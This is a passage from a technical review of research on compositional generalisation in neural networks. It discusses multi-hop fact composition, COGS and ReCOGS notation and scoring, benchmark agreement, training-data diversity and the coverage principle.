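Fu and colleagues replaced roughly half of the bridge entity's representation with the representation of its name, and accuracy on both groups approached 100% without further training. Inside the network, this replacement does much of what a written intermediate step does, because it returns the bridge entity to the layers as a familiar word.

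The low score before this change may also be partly due to the training data. Fu and colleagues' model was trained on two combinations for each fact in the first group, whereas Wang and colleagues' was trained on 7.2 for each fact that appeared in combinations. Wang and colleagues had found that more combinations per fact speed up generalisation. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) also raises doubts about transfer to new facts. It reports that a transformer with shared weights can grok without forming the expected circuit, and that a model with the circuit may generalise less well than researchers had assumed.

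### The theoretical limit on function composition

Better training might fix a trained model's failure at a task, but a mathematical proof can show that no choice of weights would succeed. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved such a limit for a single attention layer in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*. The facts are given in the prompt, which might list many people's fathers and many people's birthdays, then ask for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father.

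The layer can find the sentence that names Nicolas Chopin as the father, but it has to gather information about birthdays at the same time, before the father's name is available to it. It would therefore have to summarise all the birthdays in the prompt. Each attention head, one of several units that process the prompt in parallel, can pass on only a few numbers, so a long enough list of birthdays will not fit.

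In the proof, both functions map a set of $n$ items to another set of $n$ items. Writing down the second function in full takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. If the layer has $H$ heads, each of which produces $d$ numbers with a precision of $p$ bits, it can collect at most $H(d+1)p$ bits about that function. The extra 1 is for the total attention weight, which the layer needs to compute an average. The layer must make errors whenever

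$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n.$$

For example, with 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the capacity is 12,480 bits, and the limit applies from about 1,220 items. The guaranteed error rate, averaged over all possible functions and questions, is tiny just above that number but rises to about 30% with 10,000 items.

The proof depends on the model having only one layer. With two, the first can identify Nicolas Chopin and the second can look for his birthday, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the result breaks down for multiple layers. They also point out that the proof barely uses the first function. The obstacle is having to look something up before knowing what to look for, which can also arise with a single fact. The theorem also does not cover facts stored in a model's weights, as in Compositional Celebrities. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality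 in Transformers* (2025) proposes a different attention mechanism that avoids the one-layer limit.

The limits proved for deeper transformers concern tasks harder than two-hop questions. Peng and colleagues show that, for large enough prompts, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably decide whether a chain of permitted steps leads from one point to another. Their proof assumes a widely believed but unproven conjecture about computer memory. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit for several layers on a task in which the number of functions to compose grows with the number of layers. A two-hop question requires a 32-layer model to combine only two facts, so these theorems do not explain why such a model fails on it.

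## The case that the tests are at fault: logical forms and scoring

Kim and Linzen designed COGS to test whether a model can work out what a sentence means. The scoring program cannot compare meanings directly, so it compares logical forms, and many logical forms can express the same meaning. Wu and colleagues argue that COGS scores models on one arbitrary notation, and that details of this notation that don't affect meaning cause much of the failure that others blame on the architecture.

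Variable names are the main example. In COGS, `truck(x_1)` and `truck(x_8)` both mean only that there is a truck. Renaming a variable never changes the meaning, as long as the new name replaces the old one throughout the logical form. Yet COGS counts an output as correct only if every number matches.

A notation can lower scores by causing the test to reject outputs that have the right meaning, or by making the task harder to learn. To measure these effects, Wu and colleagues trained a small LSTM and a small transformer from scratch, with 20 random seeds for each experiment and no early stopping. On the original COGS data, the transformer scored 81.3% overall and the LSTM 32.1%. Both scored 0% on the subject-modifier test.

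### Removing redundant symbols

In COGS, each variable is three tokens: an `x`, an underscore and a number. Only the number distinguishes one variable from another. In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues deleted the other two tokens, so that `hold.theme(x_1, x_3)` became `hold.theme(1, 3)`. They then also deleted brackets and commas. The table gives percentage accuracy on lexical cases involving proper names.

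| Symbols removed | Transformer, name seen only in isolation, now an object | Transformer, name seen as subject, now an object | LSTM, name seen only in isolation, now an object | LSTM, name seen only in isolation, now a subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 74.4 | 21.9 | 69.0 |
| `x` and underscore | 81.1 | 91.9 | 18.1 | 76.5 |
| Brackets as well | 71.2 | 86.0 | 24.6 | 88.1 |
| Commas as well | 73.4 | 88.3 | 14.7 | 65.4 |

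Wu and colleagues suggest that the original notation biases models towards writing `x` after a comma. In the training data, `x` follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most frequent name, follows one only 4,279 times. This bias makes a model less likely to write a name like "Paula", which it has seen only in isolation, after a comma. Removing the `x` leaves many different numbers in that position, and none of them dominates.

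The transformer's results fit this explanation better than the LSTM's. Deleting the `x` and the underscore slightly lowered the LSTM's score on isolated names as objects. The LSTM's largest gain, from 69.0% to 88.1%, is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. But the transformer's overall score rose only from 81.3% to 83.6%, and the deletions did not significantly improve scores on the structural cases.

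### Separating length from depth

In COGS, deeper nesting also means longer outputs and higher variable numbers. If the highest number in the training data is 47, training never adjusts the model's representation of 48, which keeps its random initial values. A transformer with learned positional encodings has the same problem with positions beyond the end of the longest training sentence.

To separate these difficulties from nesting depth, Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end, renumbered the variables to match, and added between 256 and 3,072 of these longer examples to the training data. The new examples contained high variable numbers and long outputs, but no deeper nesting. Both networks then did far better than earlier sequence-to-sequence models, the best of which had scored 25% on nested clauses and 35% on nested prepositional phrases. Wu and colleagues concluded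 that most of the failure on nested clauses came from a lack of long sequences in training.

The joined examples supply high numbers, late positions and long outputs together, so the experiment does not show which of these the models needed. Deeper nesting also remains a problem in later results. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) tested the same kind of transformer on a revised benchmark whose training data includes the joined examples. The transformer scored 40% on nested prepositional phrases and 52% on nested clauses. On SLOG, transformers failed completely on deeper centre embedding even when the outputs were no longer than those in training.

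### Variable numbers and modified subjects

Full training sentences modify only objects, so models never see a modifier statement with numbers as low as those in `cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4)`, which "The cake on the table burned" requires. This statement must also come first after the semicolons, where modifier statements never appear in training. No output from models trained on the original data had the statements in that order. Wu and colleagues argue that the numbering in effect teaches models that modifiers belong late in a sentence.

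Their third experiment changed the training data in several ways:

- They moved modified objects to the front of the sentence, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended", where Emma receives the box.
- They also inserted one to three "um"s into some sentences, which shifts the numbers of the words that follow.
- In a separate version, they added participial phrases to subjects and objects, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". These phrases had either a new label, `acl`, or the existing label for prepositional phrases, `nmod`.

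The reordering and the fillers each affected 5% of the training examples with a prepositional phrase, and participial phrases went into 15% of the training examples. The table gives percentage accuracy on the subject-modifier test.

| Change to the training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Reordering | 8.1 | 18.6 |
| Reordering and fillers | 8.7 | 20.5 |
| Participial phrases, new label | 54.9 | 24.7 |
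| Participial phrases, shared label | 88.7 | 82.7 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that notation matters. Both use the same kinds of sentence and differ only in the label, yet the shared label raises the transformer's score by 58 points. But the shared label also makes the test easier, because a model that has learned to write `leaf.nmod.paint(x_1, x_4)` can produce `cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4)` by changing two words, much as it can in the lexical cases.

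Participial phrases widen the range of variable numbers, but they also give the model examples of subjects with modifiers. This adds a new way of building a noun phrase, the kind of variety that Moisio and colleagues consider the main cause of structural generalisation. Reordering and fillers are better tests of the numbering itself, although reordering also places a modified noun phrase before the verb. With both changes, the transformer still got about four in five sentences wrong.

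### ReCOGS and semantic exact match

Wu and colleagues used these results to build a revised benchmark, ReCOGS. It drops the redundant `x` and underscore and includes joined, reordered and filler examples, but no participial phrases. Random numbers replace the position-based ones, and each logical form uses its numbers consistently. Each original example appears in five versions with different numbers, which helps to bring the training set from 24,155 to 135,547 items. ReCOGS also separates each verb from the roles of its participants, as in these two logical forms for "A girl wanted to sleep":

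- COGS: `girl(x_1) AND want.agent(x_2, x_1) AND want.xcomp(x_2, x_4) AND sleep.agent(x_4, x_1)`
- ReCOGS: `girl(21) ; want(8) AND agent(8, 21) AND xcomp(8, 35) AND sleep(35) AND agent(35, 21)`

Here `xcomp` links the wanting to the sleeping that the girl wants to do.

ReCOGS has its own scoring rule, semantic exact match. An output is correct if a one-to-one renaming of its variables turns it into the expected logical form, in any order of statements. For "The bottle in the box broke", the expected form in COGS notation is:

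`*bottle(x_1) ; *box(x_4) ; bottle.nmod.in(x_1, x_4) AND break.theme(x_5, x_1)`

The table applies both scoring rules to two invented outputs.

| Output | What broke | Exact match | Semantic exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `*bottle(x_3) ; *box(x_6) ; bottle.nmod.in(x_3, x_6) AND break.theme(x_7, x_3)` | The bottle | Wrong | Right, because 3, 6 and 7 can become 1, 4 and 5 |
| `*bottle(x_3) ; *box(x_6) ; bottle.nmod.in(x_3, x_6) AND break.theme(x_7, x_6)` | The box | Wrong | Wrong, because 6 would have to become both 4 and 1 |

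The first output gives a correct interpretation, but with the numbers the phrase would have as an object. Under exact match, it scores no better than the second output, whose interpretation is wrong.

However, lenient marking alone makes little difference on modified subjects. SLOG's marking is just as lenient, yet T5 and the transformer trained from scratch scored below 1%. Wei's April 2026 parser, which never has to write a variable number, also scored below 1%. If the notation causes the failures on this test, it must do so mainly by affecting what models learn.

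ReCOGS remains hard. Both networks score near 100% on its in-distribution test, but on the subject-modifier test the LSTM scores 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%. If ReCOGS keeps the position-based numbers, the transformer's score rises to an average of 19.7% over the 20 runs that Bruns reports. Position-based numbering therefore has a benefit as well as a drawback. It leads to numbers that models have never seen in a given role, but it also lets them copy each number from a word's position, whereas with random numbers they have to remember which number stands for which thing. This supports Kim and Linzen's reason for numbering by position, which was to spare models an arbitrary choice of names.

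Under semantic exact match, the transformer still tends to take the noun closest to the verb as the agent, so the remaining failures are not just numbering errors. Bruns found that increasing the number of layers from two to three or four did not help. Bruns's hand-written transformer program for the revised notation scored 92%, so the notation does not make the task impossible for a transformer.

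### The variable-free notation

A different way to avoid arbitrary numbers is to remove variables altogether. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, did this because the kind of grammar they used to generate extra training examples cannot handle variables. In their notation, the logical form of "Camila gave a cake in a storage to Emma" is:

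`give(agent = Camila, theme = cake(nmod.in = storage), recipient = Emma)`

T5 scored 89.8% on COGS in this notation and 99.5% with the extra examples. Perfect scores on the lexical cases alone would give only 86%, so even without the extra examples T5 must have averaged at least 29% on the structural cases, compared with 3% for Yao and Koller's T5 in the original notation. The two groups trained T5 separately, so the difference may not be entirely due to notation.

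Wu and colleagues object that the variable-free forms do not always preserve the meaning. "A zebra needs to walk" becomes:

`need(agent = zebra, xcomp = walk(agent = zebra))`

The logical form doesn't indicate that the two zebras are the same animal. If one zebra needs another zebra to do the walking, and no zebra itself needs to walk, the logical form is true but the sentence is false. The notation also cannot express "A zebra saw itself" or "Every zebra ate its meal". Wu and colleagues consider keeping track of which expressions refer to the same thing one of the deepest challenges of interpretation, so they regard high scores in a notation that avoids it as partly illusory.

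Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, describe the two notations as equivalent and the conversion as reversible. Both descriptions can be accurate for the sentences in COGS. If the zebra that needs and the zebra that walks are always the same there, a program can restore the missing variable by rule, but the model no longer has to identify them as the same.

Few COGS cases depend on the references lost in sentences like this one, so that loss probably does not account for most of the rise in scores. A more likely cause is that "a cake on a table" becomes `cake(nmod.on = table)` in the new notation whether the phrase is a subject or an object, while the original notation gives it different numbers in the two positions. The new notation also groups each phrase with its modifier, so the training outputs already show part of the structure that the test is meant to examine.

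Researchers still use both notations. *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (2023) keeps the variables and cites the criticism, while *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* (2024) uses the variable-free forms. COGS scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same notation.

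### The risk of tuning the notation

A reviewer of the ReCOGS paper worried that it would encourage "LF hacking", in which researchers keep reformatting logical forms until scores rise. Wu and colleagues accept the risk but expect such experiments to be useful for now. They argue that the test does not become meaningfully easier as long as the new forms are true in the same circumstances as the old ones. Consistent gains would show which representations suit a model, and failures that persist through every change would point to real limits.

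This reply works well for deleting redundant symbols, but less well for adding participial phrases, which also changes the grammar that the training data demonstrates. Two notations can also have the same meaning even if one shows much more of the sentence's structure. A researcher who knows the answers and picks a notation by its score on the generalisation set can build the missing structure into the outputs by hand. Many adjustments are possible, since Moisio and colleagues found that even the order of the statements affects results on SLOG.

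Testing the same sentences with several kinds of output, and reporting every result, reduces this risk. Yao and Koller used syntax trees and lists of parts of speech, which have no variables to number, yet BART and T5 still scored no more than 5% on modified subjects. COGS notation makes the subject-modifier test harder, but notation alone can't easily explain those results.

### Whether benchmarks agree with one another

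If compositional generalisation is a single ability, different benchmarks for it should rank models in roughly the same order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, checked this with six models and 18 splits of four datasets. Of these, COGS and SCAN are synthetic, while GeoQuery and Spider consist of questions that people wrote about databases.

For each pair of splits, they calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.22, so, leaving ties aside, two splits agreed on which of two models was better about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Repeated runs on the same split averaged 0.76, so random variation between runs explains only part of the disagreement. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the threshold for high agreement.

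For example, BART scored 78.6% on the COGS generalisation set, close to T5's 82.9%, but 0.4% on SCAN's "jump" split, where T5 scored 95.0%.

The splits may disagree partly because they test different kinds of composition, but the source of the data affected the rankings at least as much as the kind of generalisation did. Splits that used the same method on different datasets had an average tau of 0.32, compared with 0.38 for different methods on the same dataset. Even when every split tested longer examples than those in training, the average between datasets was only 0.16. Rankings agreed more closely between human-written datasets, with an average of 0.54, than between synthetic ones, with an average of 0.22.

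These figures are imprecise because six models give only 15 pairs to compare. Some of the rankings also mean little. On the "jump" split, five of the six models scored below 1%, so their order is mostly noise. Sun and colleagues found no relationship between how difficult two splits were and how closely their rankings agreed, but that does not make a ranking of near-zero scores reliable. Their results are a good reason not to treat a COGS score as a measure of a general ability, but they do not show that models which fail on COGS have that ability.

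### Measuring compositionality without a test set

All these benchmarks depend on withholding some combinations from training. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, argue that this no longer works for large language models, because their pretraining data may include the withheld combinations. A correct answer also does not show whether the model found the underlying rule. They propose showing the model every example and asking it to write a program that reproduces them all.

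In their task, the input is a string of four letters and the output is a grid of 16 cells. Each letter has two possible values and controls four cells, so there are 16 possible strings. The best program has a separate rule for each value of each letter. That makes eight rules, each linking one letter to four cells, for a total size of 8 × 5 = 40. A program that simply lists all 16 examples links four letters to 16 cells each time, for a size of 16 × 20 = 320. If $L$ is the size of the model's program plus 20 for each example it gets wrong, the score is

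$$100 \times \frac{320 - L}{280},$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. A model can therefore do badly by listing the examples or by writing a short program that gets them wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which are well behind current ones. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 when each letter controlled a row of the grid, 57.1 when it controlled a two-by-two block and 27.3 when it controlled a column. When each letter controlled four scattered cells, o3-mini scored 0.7, and the best model, Gemini 2.5, scored 10.0. Difficulty with programming is unlikely to be the cause, because in a separate check, four models given the rules for scattered cells in words turned them into correct programs at least 98% of the time.

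The new scores also differ from those of an ordinary test. Xu and colleagues showed models half of the examples and asked for the outputs of the rest. Qwen-Max got all of them right for rows, but its programs scored 46.7. Across models, the two measures did not correlate significantly.

Showing every example solves leaked combinations, but the model then never has to handle a new combination. The score measures how compactly the model can describe data it has already seen, which is related to generalisation but not the same. The method also needs hand-made procedures for measuring the size of a program, so it is hard to extend beyond simple tasks. The original complaint about COGS also applies to it. Rows, columns and scattered cells all require eight rules of the same size, but a grid in text form runs row by row, so only the cells of a row appear next to each other. This difference in layout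 lowered o3-mini's score by 68 points, although the rules were equally complex.

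## The case that the training data is at fault

Moisio and colleagues accept that notation affects scores, but they attribute most of the failure to a lack of variety in the training data. COGS has about 400 nouns, which give a model plenty of evidence that nouns behave alike. But the dataset has only three kinds of noun phrase (a name, a noun with an article, and a noun with a prepositional phrase), and the third appears in training only as an object. The model therefore gets much less evidence that all noun phrases behave alike.

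For multi-hop questions, the corresponding claim is that a model fails to combine two facts because training showed each fact only on its own.

### More verbs in SCAN

In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) re-examined SCAN's "jump" split, on which Lake and Baroni's best network had scored 1.2%. The original training data combines only three ordinary verbs ("walk", "run" and "look") with other words. Patel and colleagues added new verbs such as "swim" and "clap", which follow the same rules, and removed some original examples so that the training set did not grow. "Jump" still appeared only once, on its own, and the test stayed the same.

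As the number of verbs increased, the accuracy of both transformers and LSTMs rose to nearly 100%. With enough verbs, a transformer did well after only 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number. The networks' representation of "jump" also became more similar to those of the other verbs, which probably made the networks more likely to apply the same rules to it. In a further test with ten verbs that appeared only on their own in the training data, the best transformer scored 94.5%.

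Adding verbs to the vocabulary seems to help only if each one appears in several combinations. In one version of the data, 10% of the verbs had 500 combined examples each, 30% had ten, and the other 60% had one. Models trained on this version generalised poorly.

Another experiment suggests that the networks learned reusable rules, but that further training could easily destroy them. Patel and colleagues trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each and then on the original SCAN data. When the second stage could change all the model's weights, it did very badly on "jump". When the second stage could change only the output layer and the representations of individual words, the model scored nearly 100%. The frozen layers evidently contained rules that also worked for a verb they had not been trained on.

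### Type diversity

Moisio and colleagues extended this idea from words to structures. They define the type diversity of a category, such as noun phrases, as the number of grammatical rules that build its members. For example, one rule builds "a cat" and "the mice" from an article and a noun. Another builds "a cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic" by adding a prepositional phrase. More sentences about cats on mats would not increase type diversity, but the first examples of "a cat chasing a mouse" would, because they need a new rule. Each verb also counts as a rule, so Patel and colleagues had increased the type diversity of verbs.

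Moisio and colleagues first re-examined the separately labelled participial phrases that Wu and colleagues had added to COGS. They kept the phrases in subjects but removed them from objects, to separate the effect of new variable numbers and positions from that of a new kind of noun phrase. The model still saw modifiers early in the sentence, with low variable numbers, but its score fell from 32.0% to 0.2%.

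Their explanation is that the model needs evidence that the two kinds of phrase belong to the same category. Prepositional phrases appear only in objects. If participial phrases appear only in subjects, the two never share a position, and nothing in the data connects them. If participial phrases appear in both positions, the model can learn from the objects that the two kinds behave alike, and infer that prepositional phrases can also go in subjects.

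They then added more kinds of noun phrase, using a slightly different notation. Each row of the table includes all the additions from the rows above it. The scores are averages over 12 random seeds.

| Addition to the training data | Example | Accuracy on the subject-modifier test | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "a cat on a mat", as object only | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| Participial phrases in subjects | "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% | 4.3 |
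| Participial phrases in objects | "a cat chasing a mouse" | 16.8% | 8.5 |
| Adjectives | "a small mouse" | 26.0% | 13.7 |
| Relative clauses | "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% | 18.2 |
| Plural nouns | "big dogs" | 69.3% | 12.7 |
| More verb tenses | "will walk" | 73.3% | 10.2 |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | "the dog a2 a deck" | 92.4% | 1.9 |

These additions lengthened the training data from about 1.7 million to 2.7 million tokens. To check whether size alone explained the improvement, Moisio and colleagues enlarged the original data by 60%, using familiar sentences with different words. The score fell from 2.1% to 1.7%, so the extra volume did not help. The verb tenses are a second control, because they add variety without adding new kinds of noun phrase. They made little difference, as Moisio and colleagues had predicted. The score rose four points, which is well within the variation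 between runs.

The last step is harder to interpret. The phrase "the dog a2 a deck" has a noun, a linking word and another noun, like "the dog on a deck". Its logical form, `PrepArtif2.a2(v1, v2)`, differs from that of a prepositional phrase only in its label. Moisio and colleagues argue that the different label still forces the model to generalise structurally. But this resemblance may have contributed as much to the jump to 92.4% as the number of noun-phrase types did. Without the artificial phrases, the model still reached 73.3% on a test where ordinary transformers usually score close to zero.

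With relative clauses included, the score had a standard deviation of about 18 points between runs on the same data. Greater variety makes the right generalisation more likely but does not guarantee that a particular model will learn it. The experiment also covers only one of the three structural cases in COGS. Moisio and colleagues left out the two kinds of nesting because they require variable names that never occur in training.

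### Words and structures under equal conditions

To compare lexical and structural generalisation directly, Moisio and colleagues created 120 variants of SCAN of roughly equal size. They varied the number of verbs, the number of ways to build a verb phrase, and the number of patterns that reorder or repeat three verb phrases. They held out one member of each category, including it in training only in a single simple example. The held-out verb was "jump", and the held-out way to build a verb phrase was "opposite", as in "walk opposite right".

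Accuracy on all three held-out items rose from about 0–3% to 60–90% as each item's own category became more diverse. The structural cases were no harder than the lexical one, which supports the claim that COGS made structures look harder by including so few of them.

However, the structural cases in these SCAN variants may have been easier than those in COGS, because each structure has its own signal word. To handle "opposite", a model only has to learn what that word does to the verb and direction beside it, which is similar to learning a new verb. In the COGS subject-modifier test, the model has already learned what "on" means and has to use the whole phrase in a new place.

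Diversity in other categories had mixed effects. Adding 90 verb-phrase patterns raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14% when there were ten extra verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% when there were 90 extra verbs. The training set was a fixed size, so more patterns meant fewer examples of each.

These results also conflict with using compound divergence to measure difficulty. Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy fell as compound divergence rose, but in the SCAN variants the two rose together, with average correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. Adding verbs that never appear in the test makes the training data less like the test data, which increases the divergence, but it also gives the model more evidence about how verbs work.

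Keysers and colleagues kept the individual elements almost equally common in training and test, while Moisio and colleagues changed both the elements and their combinations, so their results conflict less directly than they seem to. Compound divergence is clearly an unreliable guide when the vocabulary or grammar of the training data changes, but it could still be a good one when both stay the same.

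On the SLOG cases that Moisio and colleagues included, changes to the data and notation raised the average score from 27.7% to 47.7%. Most of the gain came from more varied noun phrases. But while accuracy on subjects with prepositional phrases rose from nearly zero to about 35%, accuracy on subjects with relative clauses rose only from 0% to 1.8%. A model with a single rule for all noun phrases should have handled both.

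### Facts in new combinations

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested the data explanation using facts about invented people in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They wrote biographies of 100,000 people, giving each person six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They then trained GPT-2 from scratch on five differently worded versions of each biography.

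The training data included only biographies for one group of people, the held-out group. For the exposed group, it could also include combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. Each person's friends and enemies came from their own group, so no held-out person was a bridge entity in a combined fact. After pretraining, Karmim and colleagues trained the model further on questions about 75% of the exposed people, then tested it on questions about the other 25% and the held-out group.

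Without any combined facts in pretraining, the model answered 97% of single-hop questions about held-out people and about 1% of two-hop questions. Adding two-hop questions to the later training stage raised two-hop accuracy to only 8% for exposed people and left it at 1% for held-out people. Karmim and colleagues then tried nine additions to the pretraining data, some using English sentences and some using triples, which state a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The table shows five of these additions.

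| Addition to pretraining | Exposed people, two hops | Held-out people, one hop | Held-out people, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Combined facts in sentences that name the bridge entity | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Combined facts in sentences that omit it | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Combined facts in triples that omit it | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Combined facts in all four forms | 76% | 82% | 1% |

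Naming the bridge entity did not help by itself, perhaps because the test questions omit it. In some versions the model forgot many facts about held-out people, which could explain part of its failure on two-hop questions about them. Results from a second model, which has a Llama-style architecture, largely rule out forgetting as the explanation. After training on triples that omit the bridge entity, that model correctly answered 99% of single-hop questions about held-out people but only 1% of two-hop questions.

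The 76% accuracy for exposed people is weaker evidence of composition than it seems. The test questions were new to the later training stage, but pretraining had already included combined facts about the same people, so the model may have recalled some answers without combining anything. Karmim and colleagues themselves suggest that the additions taught the model associations about particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1% even for exposed people.

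### Which kind of exposure matters

Karmim and colleagues withheld both facts in a question from combined contexts, so their experiment cannot show which omission caused the failure. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, separated the two, using a GPT-2 model and facts about artificial symbols. They removed every training question that used certain facts as a second hop. The model then failed on test questions that needed those facts as second hops, even though it had seen them as first hops. The more often a fact appeared as a second hop in training, the earlier the model learned to use it in new questions.

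Facts that had appeared only individually could eventually serve as first hops, which fits the later results of Zhang and colleagues. Ye and colleagues also found that a model trained only on two-hop questions, without the individual facts, learned to answer new combinations, but it took longer.

Their experiments also show that a model can represent the bridge entity without being able to use it. Ye and colleagues could read the right bridge entity from the model's middle layers in 92% of cases while the model was still memorising its training data and could not answer new questions. The model learned to answer new questions later, when its representations of the same bridge entity in different questions became similar.

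Karmim and colleagues concluded that a model must see an entity in combined contexts before it can answer multi-hop questions about it. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found an exception. They used Wang and colleagues' design with 200 entities instead of 2,000, and withheld 5% of the facts from all combinations. They also presented every fact a second time, preceded by a meaningless placeholder.

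The placeholder shifts the fact along by one position. In a two-hop question made up of a person and the relations "mother" and "birthplace", in that order, the model works out who the mother is at the second position and looks up her birthplace at the third. In the new format, the placeholder comes first, the mother's name second and "birthplace" third. The model is therefore trained to look up her birthplace at the same position as in a two-hop question.

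With this change, accuracy on combinations of the withheld facts rose from near zero to about 100%, although training never included those facts in a combination. Three further experiments showed what the method depends on:

- When only the withheld facts appeared in the new format, the model failed on their combinations.
- When only some of the withheld facts appeared in it, the model succeeded on some of the combinations.
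- When training included no two-hop questions at all, the model failed on every kind of two-hop question.

The other facts seem to link the new format to real two-hop questions, because they appear in both. On the full dataset of 2,000 entities, generalisation was much slower and was still incomplete when training ended.

An ordinary transformer can therefore combine the withheld facts if its training data presents them in a suitable way. But it still has to learn each fact twice. Kohli and colleagues' transformer avoids this by reusing its layers.

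### The cost of more hops

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much training data a model needs as questions get longer. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on profiles of invented people and on questions with two, three or four hops. In their larger dataset, 20 relations such as "teacher" and "instructor" link 500 people. Every question starts from one of 100 people, so there are $100 \times 20^k$ possible questions with $k$ hops.

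| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest tested training set that gave over 80% accuracy | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

On four-hop questions, the model's score jumped from 6.3% after training on a million questions to 100% after two million. Yao and colleagues describe the data required as growing exponentially with the number of hops. The exact rate is uncertain because it rests on three question lengths and they did not try fewer than 20,000 two-hop questions.

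Most of this growth seems to come from the number of possible relation sequences rather than the number of facts in the chain. Yao and colleagues restricted the first two relations in four-hop questions to one option each. This left 400 possible sequences, the same number as for ordinary two-hop questions, and the model learned the task from 20,000 questions. Training on shorter questions before longer ones also reduced the data needed, but the amount still grew with each hop.

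A model with a general rule for following one more relation would not need ten times as much data for each additional hop. These models learn to answer new questions, but they seem to need to relearn much of the task when the chain gets longer.

### The coverage principle

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, proposed a general account of which new combinations a given set of training data supports. It applies to a learner that can only replace one part of an input with another that has behaved in the same way. In a two-hop task, the correct answer is

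$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3),$$

where $f_1$ finds the bridge entity and $f_2$ finds the answer. The learner sees only complete questions and answers. Here is an invented example in which Ann's mother is also Ben's teacher, although the data never says so:

1. The training data gives the birthplace of Ann's mother as Lyon and the birthplace of Ben's teacher as Lyon. "Ann's mother" and "Ben's teacher" have produced the same answer in the same context.
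2. If they agree in every context that the data shows for both, the learner can treat them as interchangeable. Chang and colleagues call such parts functionally equivalent.
3. The data also says that a bank employs Ann's mother. By substitution, the learner can infer that a bank employs Ben's teacher.
4. All the questions that the learner can reach from the training data through such substitutions make up the coverage of that data.
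5. If no training question asks who employs this woman under any description, the question about her employer is outside the coverage. The data then gives this learner no basis for an answer.

One shared answer is weak evidence that two parts are equivalent, since two different women could both come from Lyon. Chang and colleagues therefore let $k$ be the number of shared contexts a learner needs before it treats the parts as equivalent.

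A test of this account used GPT-2 models, 50 symbols and randomly generated functions, so that the models could not rely on any other regularity. After the models trained on 10,000 examples, their accuracy outside the coverage was still 2%, the chance level. Inside the coverage, the models learned faster when more shared contexts supported a substitution.

Chang and colleagues also calculated how the required amount of data grows with the number of symbols, $n$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, full generalisation within the coverage requires at least about

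$$n^{2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

examples. The exponent is 2 if one shared context is enough and approaches 2.5 as $k$ increases. The measured exponent for two-hop tasks was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as much data. It hardly changed between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. A later version of the paper, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025), proves that the predicted rate of growth is sufficient as well as necessary, and reports the same pattern in Mamba, an architecture that is not a transformer.

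The same reasoning applies to the participial-phrase experiment. The training data must contain prepositional and participial phrases in the same position before a model can infer that one can replace the other.

The coverage principle limits pattern matching rather than neural networks in general. The later version defines pattern matching as generalisation within the coverage, so a model that succeeds outside it must be using some other method. Chang and colleagues mention two such methods. A model can exploit properties of a function, such as the order of its inputs not mattering, or it can reuse the same operation at different steps, as transformers that share weights across layers do. How far a model can go beyond its data therefore depends partly on its architecture.

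### Practice on many small grammars

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer to learn new words and rules from a few examples, a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. Each training episode has its own randomly generated grammar, a set of study examples and a new instruction to carry out. In one episode, the examples might show how to "jump", "jump twice" and "skip", and the model would have to "skip twice". Words and their meanings change between episodes, so the model has to work out the meanings from the study examples and combine them instead of relying on memorised ones.

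Lake and Baroni compared the model with 25 people on a made-up language. After 14 study examples, people gave the systematic answer to 80.7% of new instructions and the model to 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the model 77.8%.

The model also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word into exactly one symbol. But Lake and Baroni had put such mistakes in the training data at roughly the human rate, so the similarity is not independent evidence that the model reasons as people do. The comparison also used the most systematic of ten training runs.

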